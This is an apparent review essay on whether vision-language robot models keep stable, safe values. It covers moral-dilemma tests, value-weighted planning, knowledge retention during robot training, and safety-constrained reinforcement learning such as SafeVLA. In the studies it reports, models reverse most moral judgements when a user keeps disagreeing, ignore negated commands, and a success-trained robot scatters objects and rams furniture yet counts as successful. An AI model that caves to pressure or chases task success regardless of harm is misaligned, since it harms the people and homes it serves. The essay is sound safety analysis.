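A family can rely on a planner's priorities only if they stay the same in the same situation. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, using Moral Dilemma Simulation, a program that generates dilemmas as text and as video-game-style pictures. They made 84,240 versions of 23 dilemmas, mostly changing one factor at a time, such as the number of lives at stake or whether the decision-maker benefits.

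Six models faced the dilemmas in three forms. In text mode, they read a short description. In caption mode, they described the picture, copied out the text printed in it, and decided from those notes. In image mode, they decided directly from the picture. Caption and image modes give the models nearly the same information, so a difference in their decisions suggests an effect of the visual input itself.

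One experiment varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost by acting from 1:10 to 10:1. With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act in about 10 per cent of cases at the worst ratio and 60 per cent at the best. With pictures, it acted in 30 to 35 per cent of cases whatever the ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B acted about 10 per cent of the time with text and almost always with pictures, even when acting would kill ten people to save one. Personal benefit lowered LLaVA's odds of acting by about 16 per cent with text but raised them by about 58 per cent with pictures.

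Some models changed less. The numbers affected Gemini-2.5-flash's choices more consistently, though the model often refused to answer in text and caption modes and almost never did in image mode. Qwen3-VL-32B was steadier than the 8-billion-parameter version.

Yang and colleagues compare the effect to fast, intuitive thinking in people, but their results don't establish that mechanism. They checked that the models could copy the printed text with over 95 per cent similarity, but a model can copy a number correctly and still give it little weight in a decision. Whether some of the changes they describe count as degradation is debatable. The models favoured women over men and the poor over the rich when given text, and these preferences shrank towards zero with pictures, which many people would consider fairer. Ignoring the number of lives is much harder to defend.

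In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether the behaviour in a picture and its accompanying text was morally acceptable. They then made five kinds of change, each adding material without altering the scene or what was right or wrong in it. On average, the models reversed 40.3 per cent of their judgements. That figure includes deliberate attempts to mislead them, but two of the changes resemble things that could happen in an ordinary home. When a user kept disagreeing for up to five turns, the models reversed about 59 per cent of their judgements. When the picture contained an added symbol, such as a tick or a cross, they reversed about one in eight.

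Larger models did not consistently keep to their judgements better than smaller ones under repeated disagreement. Gemma 3 reversed about 78 per cent of its judgements at 4 billion parameters and 90 per cent at 27 billion, while InternVL3 reversed 51 per cent at 2 billion and 14 per cent at 38 billion. Prompts reminding the models of their safety policies restored only 22 per cent of the reversed judgements, and prompts asking them to review their own answers restored only 38 per cent.

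Liu and colleagues found that added words did more damage than altered pictures. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' findings because the two studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues moved the whole dilemma from text into a picture, while Liu and colleagues made small additions to a scene that already had both text and a picture. Some of the older models Liu and colleagues tested also resisted altered pictures only because they took in little of what the pictures showed.

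Qwen3-VL-2B was evaluated on both this test and RobotValues. It reversed about 81 per cent of its moral judgements when a user kept disagreeing, yet it followed only 18.5 per cent of conflicting requests to put another value first. The tasks are quite different, since one has two possible answers and the other about seven. Still, a family would want roughly the opposite behaviour, with the robot letting its owner choose between acceptable priorities but refusing a harmful action however often someone demands it.

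### Turning weighted values into a plan

One way to make priorities more stable is to write them down as numbers and use them to choose the robot's goals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built a system of this kind called ValuePlanner. It uses seven values adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values: physical security, security of the surroundings, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the home) and enrichment (doing everyday things with care). A list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ describes how much a particular agent cares about each. The system looks for a sequence of actions $\tau$ with the highest total

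$$\Delta V(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{w}^{\top}\Delta\mathbf{V}_t$$

where $\Delta\mathbf{V}_t$ lists how much step $t$ advances each value. Suppose that cleaning the kitchen adds 6 points of stewardship and 1 of pleasure, while playing a game adds 1 and 7. An agent with weights of 0.8 for stewardship and 0.2 for pleasure gets 5.0 from cleaning and 2.2 from playing, so it cleans. With the weights swapped, it gets 2.0 and 5.8, so it plays.

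GPT-4.1 proposes a list of subgoals, each described as a finished state, such as a cup being full. A second instance checks the list against the weights and criticises it, and the first instance revises it, for up to four rounds. Then a conventional planning program, Fast Downward, searches for actions that reach each subgoal under fixed rules about what the agent can do with each object. After each subgoal, GPT-4.1 reconsiders the rest of the list.

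This arrangement prevents the language model from inventing actions that the rules forbid. Zhang and colleagues go further and treat a failed search as proof that a subgoal is unreachable. But they gave the planning program only 15 seconds per subgoal, so a failed search may just have run out of time.

ValuePlanner was tested in a simulated home with 94 objects, using five sets of weights and two starting conditions, such as rested or exhausted. GPT-5 scored how much each run advanced each value. ValuePlanner's average total was 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best of four alternative methods, and it used a wider range of actions. Thirteen people also compared pairs of runs, and their judgements correlated strongly with GPT-5's scores.

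However, ValuePlanner did no better than ReAct, a simpler method that reasons one step at a time, at showing which values mattered most to the agent. When GPT-5 inferred the order of the values from the agent's behaviour, agreement with the true order was 0.80 for ValuePlanner and 0.81 for ReAct. Removing the step that reconsiders the list raised ValuePlanner's total slightly, to 18.3, although more actions failed. Scores varied so much between runs that this increase may be due to chance.

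The larger problem for household robots is that these values belong to the agent, which gets hungry and tired and lives alone. Zhang and colleagues merged care for others and rule-following into stewardship because the simulated home has no other people in it. ValuePlanner can therefore choose between relaxing and cleaning, but the tests don't include anything like the crying woman in the hallway. The scoring would also need to change, because GPT-5 rates each value from 0 to 10, so a plan that damages a value can score no worse than one that neglects it.

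### Whose values should a robot have?

A robot that serves a household would also need someone to set its weights. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that no choice of values can fully align an autonomous robot. They focus mainly on robots capable of open-ended learning, which keep acquiring skills and goals their designers didn't foresee.

One possible way to align a robot is to make it a moral agent, a machine that can tell right from wrong and chooses to act accordingly. This may require something like consciousness, which nobody knows how to build, and it is doubtful whether people should create such a being to use as a tool. Even if they did, an autonomous moral agent might arrive at values different from ours.

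The other way is to give the robot a moral framework, either by encoding it or by teaching it. van Lier and colleagues see four difficulties:

- Somebody has to choose the framework, and not everyone can take part.
- A short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one is likely to contain conflicts.
- People's values change over time.
- Engineers may be unable to capture all the exceptions and background assumptions that people rely on.

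They conclude that some misalignment is inevitable, and that developers should ask when it is acceptable instead of only trying to reduce it. They compare this to designing a playground, where children will sometimes fall however good the design is, so builders limit the height and soften the ground. They consider misalignment acceptable if the remaining risk meets three conditions. The possible harm must have credible limits. The risk must be justifiable, which depends on who bears it and whether they had any say. And people must be able to revise the assessment as they learn more.

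Developers would first make the robot's abilities and limits predictable, and experts would then decide where it can be used. Next, an organisation such as a hospital or museum would introduce it gradually and work out which behaviours it may learn. Families could have one at home only after that, within those boundaries.

Someone can accept all four difficulties and still defend encoding values. An incomplete set of values may prevent many harms, just as an incomplete building code prevents many fires. People can also amend a written framework as their values change. The RobotValues results suggest that technical realisation is at least partly a matter of training, though only for choices from a list.

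The alternative has the same difficulties. Someone has to select the experts and decide which risks are justified. The hospital has to settle conflicts between patients, staff and managers, and engineers have to turn the permitted behaviours into constraints on the robot. So someone still has to decide whose values to use, but van Lier and colleagues give that decision to institutions that can test an answer and change it.

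This reply answers the claim that encoding values is futile, but not the more modest claim that it is insufficient. A robot could follow its framework closely and still impose a serious risk on someone who never agreed to it, such as a visiting child. The staged approach deals with that risk more directly, but its weakest point may be the move from an organisation to a home. A hospital might reasonably let a robot enter a patient's room unannounced to check for a fall, but a family might not want that in a teenager's bedroom.

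## Does what the language model knows about harm carry over into the robot's movements?

A VLA starts as a vision-language model whose training data included a great deal about scalds, knives and small children. What the model learned from that data can protect people only if it survives training on robot demonstrations and then affects the motor commands.

### How robot training erases knowledge

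The imitation loss measures only how well the network reproduces demonstrated movements, so training can change any weight if doing so lowers the loss, including weights the network needs to tell colours apart or answer questions about a picture. Engineers call the resulting decline in earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, trained a robot arm to pick up a green mug, then added a pink mug to the table and asked for that one. The arm picked up the green mug in 90 per cent of trials. They conclude that training had erased the network's knowledge of colour, but this result alone doesn't prove it, because the demonstrations all used the green mug. The network may still have distinguished the colours but learned to ignore the colour named in the instruction. In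 a more direct test, they asked the network questions about photographs at intervals during training, and it lost 94 per cent of its original accuracy within 10,000 steps.

*AEGIS* (Singh, 2026) explains the damage by comparing gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, in one middle layer of a 3-billion-parameter model. When the model was learning to answer questions about images, the 20 strongest directions held about 38 per cent of the gradient's energy (its squared size), compared with more than 92 per cent when it was learning robot actions. This makes sense because an answer involves choosing among some 257,000 possible tokens, while a movement is seven numbers per time step. Singh argues that the strong gradients from the action data, concentrated in a few directions, overwhelm the finer distinctions the model learned earlier.

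How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training. In Singh's experiment, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of picture questions that require outside knowledge, only from 60.15 to 57.36 per cent. But he trained on 12,000 samples, while Dalal and colleagues trained a model one-sixth the size on about 320,000, at ten times the learning rate. The 94 per cent figure may therefore not be typical of VLAs.

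One common remedy is co-training, which mixes questions about ordinary pictures into the robot data. But the network learns language from web images and movement from robot images, and the training never compares the two on the same scene. As a result, the network can describe a movement to the left while the arm moves right.

Dalal and colleagues measured this by asking several VLAs, in the middle of a task, which of six directions the gripper should move next. The answer matched the actual movement in 14.3 per cent of cases for a co-trained model and 16.8 per cent for one trained only on actions, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing. Some of the mismatch probably comes from networks that can no longer answer questions at all, rather than from networks that encode the direction but move differently. Either way, a safety check that relied on the robot's description of its next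 movement would be close to useless for these models.

### Holding on to knowledge and tying it to movement

Anchor-Align, the method Dalal and colleagues propose, adds two terms to the ordinary action loss:

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{anchor}} + 0.02\,L_{\text{align}}$$

The first addition is a form of representation anchoring. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original vision-language model and run it on the same images and instructions as the model in training. At every layer, they compare the two models' internal representations and penalise the difference:

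$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{u \in D}\frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(H^{S}_{u}[i,j]-H^{A}_{u}[i,j]\big)^2$$

Here $D$ is the set of layers, $N$ is the number of image patches and words, and $d$ is the number of features per patch or word. $H^S_u$ contains the features at layer $u$ of the model in training, and $H^A_u$ contains those of the frozen copy. The loss is zero if the model represents the scene exactly as it did before robot training.

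The second addition teaches the model to name the movement it is about to make. For each short run of demonstrated actions, a program averages the gripper's motion, discards the run if the gripper barely moves, and finds the axis with the most motion. It then labels the run "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" or "backward". If the arm carries a pan around a child with an average motion of 0.4 to the left, 0.2 up and 0.1 forward, the label is "left". The alignment loss is $-\log p(w)$, where $p(w)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct word $w$, based on the same image and instruction it uses to predict the action.

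Dalal and colleagues tested the method in simulation on variants of LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks. LIBERO-PRO rewords instructions, replaces objects and swaps their positions. LIBERO-Plus changes the lighting, camera angle, background and several other factors. CALVIN, a separate test, gives the robot five instructions in a row in a new environment. The team also ran trials on physical robots, with 20 attempts per condition.

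| Test | Ordinary training | Anchor-Align |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, average success | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| LIBERO-PRO, swapped positions only | 2.3% | 22.6% |
| LIBERO-Plus, average success | 85.1% | 90.3% |
| CALVIN, all five instructions completed | 73.1% | 77.9% |
| Physical robot, cable into a holder of a new colour | 10% | 50% |
| Physical robot, plate of tomatoes set down on a box | 5% | 100% |
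| Tomatoes still on the plate, average | 6.3% | 60% |

The simulated gains persisted when the researchers repeated the LIBERO training with five random seeds. With Anchor-Align, the model kept about 65 per cent of its original accuracy on questions about pictures. Freezing the backbone completely would keep all of it, but a frozen model succeeded in only 43.1 per cent of LIBERO-PRO tasks. In the mug test, the arm now picked up the pink mug every time but placed it on the plate in only 40 per cent of trials.

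A control experiment helps explain the improvement. When the researchers scrambled the six direction words, so that "right" labelled forward motion, the LIBERO-PRO average fell back to 61.4 per cent. With unrelated words such as "purple" and "music", it was 63.3 per cent. The model had to separate the same six kinds of movement in each case, so the benefit seems to depend on what the model had already learned about the words' meanings. This is good evidence that pretrained knowledge can improve a robot's movements, at least when the knowledge concerns directions.

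Agreement between the stated and actual direction rose to 78.4 per cent. Attempts with more agreement tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.51), although Dalal and colleagues note that this doesn't show agreement caused the success. The label is as coarse as the written reasoning in Gemini Robotics 1.5, since "left" doesn't specify the speed or the distance from the child.

None of these tests measured safety or values. In one, a two-armed robot grasps a bottle from a person walking past, and its success rate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. That rate doesn't show whether the gripper struck or squeezed the person's hand. For safety, the researchers capped the speed of the single-arm robot's commands after the model produced them, which doesn't depend on anything the model knows. The tomato test comes closest to carrying a pan of water, and even with Anchor-Align, the robot lost an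 average of about three of its eight tomatoes per trip.

### Removing the damaging part of an update

Singh's method, AEGIS, also tries to preserve the original representations, but it does so by editing the gradient. Before robot training, he runs the original model on 3,000 picture questions and records the mean $\mu^0$ and standard deviation $\sigma^0$ of each feature in every layer. During training, he calculates the same statistics for each batch of robot data, $\mu^t$ and $\sigma^t$, and measures how far each layer has drifted:

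$$W_\ell = \frac{1}{d}\lVert \mu^t_\ell-\mu^0_\ell\rVert^2+\frac{1}{d}\lVert \sigma^t_\ell-\sigma^0_\ell\rVert^2$$

This is a simple case of the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how much one distribution would have to move to match another. It gives each layer a second gradient, $g_{\text{ot}}$, alongside the action gradient $g_{\text{task}}$. A gradient points in the direction that increases a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, a step that improves the actions also increases the drift. In that case, AEGIS subtracts the conflicting part:

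$$g_{\text{final}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{task}}, g_{\text{ot}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{ot}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{ot}}$$

For example, suppose a layer has only two weights, with $g_{\text{task}} = (3, -1)$ and $g_{\text{ot}} = (0, 2)$. The inner product is $-2$, so the method adds half of $g_{\text{ot}}$ to $g_{\text{task}}$ and gets $(3, 0)$. The model keeps learning the action through the first weight and doesn't change the second. If the inner product is zero or positive, the method doesn't change the action gradient.

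About half of the layers had a conflict at any given step, but the subtraction removed only 0.62 per cent of the gradient's energy on average. After 1,500 steps, accuracy on OK-VQA was 60.23 per cent, close to the original model's 60.15. LoRA, a common method that restricts training to a small set of added weights, gave 59.32 per cent. AEGIS increased training time by about 40 per cent.

The mechanism calls for some caution. The reference statistics come from everyday photographs and the live statistics from a robot's camera, so part of the measured drift is the difference between the two kinds of picture. Anchor-Align avoids this by running both models on the same robot images. The optimiser, AdamW, also rescales each weight's gradient after the subtraction, so the actual step may still have a component that increases the drift.

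The larger limitation is that Singh never ran the model on a robot, even a simulated one. He found that the model's error in predicting recorded actions fell about as fast as in ordinary training, but he left measuring success at real tasks to future work. So the AEGIS results show that the model kept its ability to answer questions, but not that this ability would affect how a robot acts.

Singh didn't measure safety or values either. A model that still recognises a pan and a child plausibly also retains the knowledge that hot water scalds, but ordinary picture questions don't test this. Anchoring also preserves whatever the original model contained, good or bad. A developer could anchor a VLA to a model that already had safety training, such as Gemini Robotics-ER after its post-training on ASIMOV, but neither paper includes this experiment.

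### Clear instructions, unchanged movements

Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, tested whether a change in an instruction changes the action. They kept the camera image and the robot's position fixed and altered only the words, for example from "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". They then compared the model's next action $a$ with its new action $a'$:

$$D(a,a') = \left\lVert \frac{a-a'}{\sigma_a}\right\rVert_2$$

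where the division by $\sigma_a$, the usual spread of each action dimension, puts all the dimensions on the same scale. Even a harmless rewording changes the numbers slightly. The researchers therefore counted an action as changed only if $D$ exceeded the 95th percentile of the differences that rewordings produced.

When the instruction named a different object, a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, identified the new target in every case, but OpenVLA's action changed in only 6.8 per cent of cases. The threshold for counting an action as changed was set so that 5 per cent of harmless rewordings would pass it, so naming a different object made hardly more difference than rephrasing the request. When the instruction described the target by its position, such as "the object to the right of the black bowl", Qwen found it 95.8 per cent of the time and OpenVLA's action changed in 7.7 per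 cent of cases. Octo, another open robot model, did better, changing its action in 42.7 per cent of cases when the target was named and 37.5 per cent when it was described by position.

Qwen's success shows that the instructions were clear, but OpenVLA may still have failed to identify the target. Jin and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to identify the target object from OpenVLA's internal representations. For targets described by position, the classifiers identified the right object in all 180 test cases, while the action changed in 9.4 per cent. The information was therefore present in the network, but the classifiers' success doesn't prove that the part of the network producing movements uses it.

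Two nearby objects can require almost the same first movement, so the researchers tested 44 pairs of targets more than 45 degrees apart. OpenVLA's action changed in only 4.5 per cent of them. They also let a version of OpenVLA run for 20 steps from identical starting positions. It approached the new target in 70 per cent of runs when told to, and in 80 per cent of runs when told to pick up the original object.

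Instructions not to act had little effect either. For 93.2 per cent of negated commands, such as "do not pick up the black bowl", OpenVLA's action stayed close to its action for the original command. This figure may understate the problem, since the test counts any sufficiently different action as inhibited, even if the arm moves somewhere else instead of staying still.

Jin and colleagues also built VISA, a check between the model and the robot. For each instruction, Qwen fills in a short form listing the target, whether it exists, and which actions the instruction allows or forbids. If the instruction is valid, VISA passes the VLA's action through unchanged; otherwise, it withholds the action. On blank, impossible and negated commands written from templates, VISA reduced blind execution from 92.7 to 2.8 per cent, and 94 per cent of normal commands still got through.

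The results were weaker on 300 invalid instructions that didn't follow the templates. VISA withheld action on 78 per cent of them, while simply asking Qwen whether to proceed stopped 87 per cent and also let more normal commands through. VISA had most trouble with ambiguous references and contradictory instructions, both of which are common in real families, and it was right about only half of them.

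For instructions that pass, a further test called ActCheck compares the direction of the gripper's motion with the directions to the requested object and to a competing one. It flags the action unless the motion points more clearly towards the requested object. ActCheck doesn't examine rotation, the gripper, contact forces or the risk of collision, so it would pass a movement straight towards the table even if the child were standing in the way. Jin and colleagues state that VISA isn't a complete robot safety system.

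### Training a robot to keep still

The studies so far concern mugs, bowls and directions, but *RoboShackles* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with injury. Developers can't ethically record robots hurting people, so the researchers generated examples of this from DROID, an open collection of real robot videos.

To create clips of direct harm, Qwen3-VL describes what the robot does in a video and writes an instruction for editing the first frame. An image editor then replaces the object the robot handles with a knife or other cutting tool and, if nobody is already visible, adds a human hand where the movement will end. Qwen3-VL describes the harmful action, and the video generator Wan2.7 produces the rest of the clip. For indirect harm, the edits set up fires, electrical hazards, overflowing water or falling objects. An example is a full sink under a tap that the robot is about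 to turn on. People then review every clip and discard implausible ones.

The result was 7,200 hazardous clips. The researchers reserved 1,200 for testing, 200 in each of six categories, with instructions in Chinese, Japanese, English and Swahili. They paired the other 6,000 with the original safe demonstrations to make a training set of 12,000.

Thirteen models were each given the first frame and the instruction. A response counted as safe only if every predicted movement of the arm stayed below 0.01 on the model's own action scale. By this measure, the models acted unsafely in 95.67 to 100 per cent of cases. They almost never responded to danger by staying still, which isn't surprising, because their robot training rewards movement. The result doesn't show how often the movements would have injured someone, since even pulling a knife away from a hand would count as unsafe.

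The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, WoG, on the training set. For hazardous clips, they replaced the recorded action with no movement at all. They also added a loss on the model's internal prediction of what happens next:

$$L_{\text{rep}} = \begin{cases} 1-\cos(O,f) & \text{for safe clips}\\[2pt] \max\big(0,\ \cos(O,f)-0.2\big) & \text{for hazardous clips}\end{cases}$$

where $O$ represents the future frames, $f$ is the model's prediction from the current image and instruction, and the cosine measures their similarity. Training pulls predictions towards safe futures and pushes them away from harmful ones. This is an odd way to teach a robot to anticipate harm, since it penalises the model for representing the injury that's about to happen.

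The share of unsafe responses fell from 98.92 to 9.67 per cent. The final rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for scenes with a hand to 18 per cent for falling objects. The true improvement may be slightly smaller, because Yin and colleagues compared six values of the loss margin, including 0.2, on the same test clips and reported the best result.

Performance on ordinary simulated tasks mostly declined. Average success fell from 73.7 to 64.1 per cent on one version of a Google robot test and from 54.9 to 52.7 per cent on the other. The effect on a second robot, WidowX, is unclear because the results table shows a drop from 46.9 to 43.8 per cent, while the text reports a rise to 49.0 per cent.

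The main weakness is that every test clip is hazardous, so a robot that never moves would score well, as it would if judged on safety cost alone. WoG still moves in the ordinary tasks, but these use simulated scenes that look quite different from the clips, so they don't show whether it would freeze unnecessarily when a hand rests safely on a kitchen counter.

The model could also learn to stop when it detects traces of image editing, because all the hazardous training scenes were edited and the safe ones weren't. The test scenes were made the same way, so a model that had learned this would still do well on them. Adding edited but harmless scenes, such as one with a wooden spoon in place of the knife, would help to rule this out.

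Even if WoG learned to recognise danger, it learned only one response, staying still, from labelled examples. SafeVLA instead lets a simulated robot act and penalises the unsafe events that follow. Staying still is a good response when a robot is about to pick up a knife near someone's hand, but not when the danger emerges halfway through a task. Yin and colleagues plan to collect examples of robots resolving hazards, and they warn that good scores on the benchmark don't guarantee safety in the real world.

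### The assumed link

The best-supported claim is that developers can train a VLA without losing most of its general knowledge. Anchor-Align shows that some of this knowledge, about colours and directions, can improve what the robot does in new conditions. *STAGE* shows that the transfer isn't automatic, because a target can be readable inside the network and barely affect the movement. *RoboShackles* shows that a model can learn to stop in scenes that resemble its hazardous training examples, but it learned this directly from those examples, so the result isn't evidence that its earlier knowledge about injury made it stop.

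It remains an assumption that retaining the knowledge that hot water scalds makes a VLA carry it more carefully. The method in *STAGE* could test this by keeping the image of the pan, the child and the table fixed and changing only the instruction, from "carry the pan of cold water" to "carry the pan of boiling water". If the knowledge affects the movement, the arm should slow down, wait or take a wider path. Running the same test on models trained with and without anchoring would show whether preserving the knowledge makes any difference.

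## How does training under a safety cost limit work?

*RoboShackles* taught a model to freeze by showing it labelled pictures of danger. Reinforcement learning instead lets the robot act, usually in simulation, and makes the actions that led to good outcomes more probable. The usual reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't measure harm done along the way, just as a success rate doesn't. Training under a safety cost limit measures that harm separately and sets a limit on it.

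### Reward with a cap on cost

The mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step $t$ the robot is in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward $r_t$ and a safety cost $c_t$. A policy $\pi$, which here is the VLA, gives the probability of each action. The problem is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ J_c(\pi)\le d, \qquad J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

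where $d$ is the limit and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can give later steps less weight. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, across scenes and instructions. If there are several kinds of cost, each can have its own limit.

Networks learn by following the slope of a single score, and a separate condition doesn't fit into that. The Lagrangian method therefore combines reward and cost:

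$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of safety cost lowers a policy's score. Training looks for the policy with the highest score when $\lambda$ takes whatever value is worst for that policy. If a policy exceeds the cost limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers its score without bound. If it stays within the limit, the worst $\lambda$ is zero or makes no difference, so its score equals its reward. The policy with the best worst-case score is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that respect the limit.

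In practice, training alternates between two updates. It improves the policy a little at the current price, then measures the average cost over recent episodes and adjusts the price with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is $d=3$, the step size is $\eta=0.05$ and $\lambda$ starts at 0. Policy A succeeds 90 per cent of the time at an average cost of 10, while policy B succeeds 85 per cent of the time at a cost of 2. While $\lambda$ is 0, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.85, so A is preferred. One update under A raises $\lambda$ to $0.05\times(10-3)=0.35$. Now A scores $0.90-0.35\times 7=-1.55$ and B scores $0.85+0.35\times 1=1.20$, so training moves to B.

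If these were the only two policies, training would keep switching between A and B. Each update under B lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05, so after seven of them $\lambda$ is back to zero and A scores higher again. One round under A and seven under B have an average cost of $(10+7\times 2)/8=3$, exactly the limit. This is also the best possible mixture. B alone is one unit below the limit, and using A for one round in eight raises average success from 85 to about 85.6 per cent. An optimiser will let cost rise all the way to the limit if doing so increases reward.

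A real network changes gradually, so its behavior usually swings less abruptly, but the weight on the safety cost can still rise too high or fall too low. *PID-Lagrangian*, one of several variants that *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) lists, is meant to dampen these swings by also adjusting the weight according to the current cost and how fast it is changing.

Reward shaping is a simpler alternative that subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. In the example, B scores higher than A only if the multiple is above 0.00625. Developers rarely know this break-even value in advance, and it differs between tasks. With a limit, they choose how much cost to allow, and training finds the multiple.

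### Turning household accidents into costs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method in *SafeVLA* to a robot that moves around a house and picks things up. They started from SPOC, a transformer that had learned from millions of frames of expert demonstrations. Their procedure has four stages: modelling the safety requirements, eliciting unsafe behaviour, constraining the policy and testing the result.

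Modelling means turning each requirement into a condition that a program can check. Some conditions concern a single step, such as touching a gas canister. Others concern a sequence, such as bumping a table and causing a knife to fall off it. When a sequence is unsafe, the program assigns the cost to its last step. The researchers defined five kinds of hazard:

- A corner is a tight space where the robot gets stuck and keeps colliding with its surroundings. In one video, a robot looking for a rolling pin becomes trapped in a narrow hallway.
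- A blind spot is an obstacle the robot saw earlier but can no longer see. The program keeps a list of recently seen objects and records a violation if the robot hits one that has left its view.
- A fragile collection is a group of movable objects standing close together. The program finds these clusters from the objects' positions and checks whether the robot disturbs them while reaching for something else.
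- A critical point is a precariously placed object, such as a knife balanced on the edge of a table. To find such objects, the program gives everything in the scene a tiny push of 0.2 newtons, notes what moves, and puts it all back.
- Dangerous equipment includes lit stovetops, exposed wiring, handsaws and, in these randomly furnished houses, grenades. Any contact counts as a violation.

The simulator has complete information about the scene, so it can nudge every object to check its stability and then put everything back. Nobody could do this in a real kitchen, but the check is needed only during training. The network sees only the images from two cameras, so it has to learn what an unstable object looks like.

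A robot learns nothing from a cost limit about hazards that never occur in training, so the second stage is designed to produce many of them. The researchers built the Safety-CHORES benchmark by adding their safety conditions to an existing set of household tasks in the simulator AI2-THOR. The benchmark uses 150,000 generated houses and more than 800,000 models of objects. In Safety-ObjNav, the robot has to find an object in the house. In Safety-PickUp, it has to pick up an object already in view, and Safety-Fetch combines the two tasks.

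The robot chooses from 20 actions, such as driving 20 centimetres, turning by 6 or 30 degrees, or moving the arm by 2 or 10 centimetres. These actions are much coarser than the motor commands of most VLAs described so far, and too coarse to keep a pan of water level. An episode counts as a failure after 600 steps. The robot is tested in houses it did not see in training, about one for every ten training houses.

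None of the five hazards involves a person. In the pan example, the robot would incur a cost for touching the stove but not for passing close to the child. It would incur the stove cost even if the parent had asked it to cook, because the conditions don't depend on the instruction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and want later versions to take the instruction into account.

### Cost and success after training

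In the third stage, the researchers fine-tuned SPOC with the Lagrangian method. They set the limit for each task at 20 per cent of the safety cost that FLaRe, their main baseline, reached by the end of training. FLaRe starts from the same imitation-trained model but uses reinforcement learning for task success alone. It trained for at least as many steps as SafeVLA, so SafeVLA did not benefit from longer training. The researchers also trained a version of FLaRe with reward shaping, using a fixed penalty of 1.

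The table shows the success rate and the average cost per episode, which is the sum of the costs for disturbed objects and for collisions that could damage the robot.

| Method | Find an object | Pick it up | Fetch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC-DINOv2) | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
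| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that cumulative cost was 83.58 per cent lower than FLaRe's and success was 3.85 per cent higher. The first figure comes from adding up the costs of the three tasks, which fell from 62.8 to 10.3. Fetching accounts for more than two-thirds of FLaRe's total, so it largely determines the overall reduction, but the cost fell by at least 81 per cent in every task.

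The figure for success is a relative increase. Average success rose from about 78 to 81 per cent, which is 3 percentage points, or 3.85 per cent of the starting rate. With between 171 and 200 test scenes per task, this difference could easily be chance. In the pick-up task, it amounts to about three extra successes. The more cautious reading is that SafeVLA cut the safety cost without reducing success, which is still a good result, since one might expect a more careful robot to finish fewer tasks.

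FLaRe's results also show why success alone is a poor training target. It succeeded at fetching about four times as often as the imitation-trained model, but its safety cost was three times as high. In a video on the *SafeVLA* project page, a baseline robot told to find and hold a bowl pushes a cooler across the floor, scatters billiard balls and repeatedly rams a drawer with its arm. It then picks up the bowl, so the episode counts as a success.

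The fixed penalty is the most informative comparison because it also includes safety in training but can't adjust how much safety counts. It more than halved FLaRe's cost for finding and fetching, but it lowered success at fetching by over 15 points and didn't reduce the cost of picking up. SafeVLA did better on both measures in every task. But the researchers tried only one penalty, and the example of policies A and B shows how much the results depend on its size. A penalty tuned separately for each task might close part of the gap, but would require many more training runs.

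In the object-finding task, the researchers also tried limits of 50, 20 and 10 per cent of FLaRe's cost, and SafeVLA's cost stayed within each one. This suggests that developers can use the limit to control how careful the robot is, at least in scenes like those it trained on.

### The worst episodes

An average can hide a few episodes with very high costs, so the fourth stage includes checking the distribution of costs. Zhang and colleagues found no SafeVLA episode with a cost above 10, and SafeVLA's highest episode cost was about one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. This is hard to reconcile with SafeVLA's average cost of 8.1 on the fetching task. If no fetching episode had exceeded 10, most would have needed costs above 5 to produce that average. The episodes they plotted may therefore come from an easier task.

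The researchers then tested whether a robot is more dangerous when it fails at its task. For FLaRe, high safety costs were correlated with failure. For SafeVLA, they found no correlation at the 1 per cent significance level and concluded that safety costs and failure are independent. The test doesn't establish independence, since it could have missed a weak correlation, but the contrast with FLaRe is useful because a household robot will often fail and its owners need it not to break things when it does.

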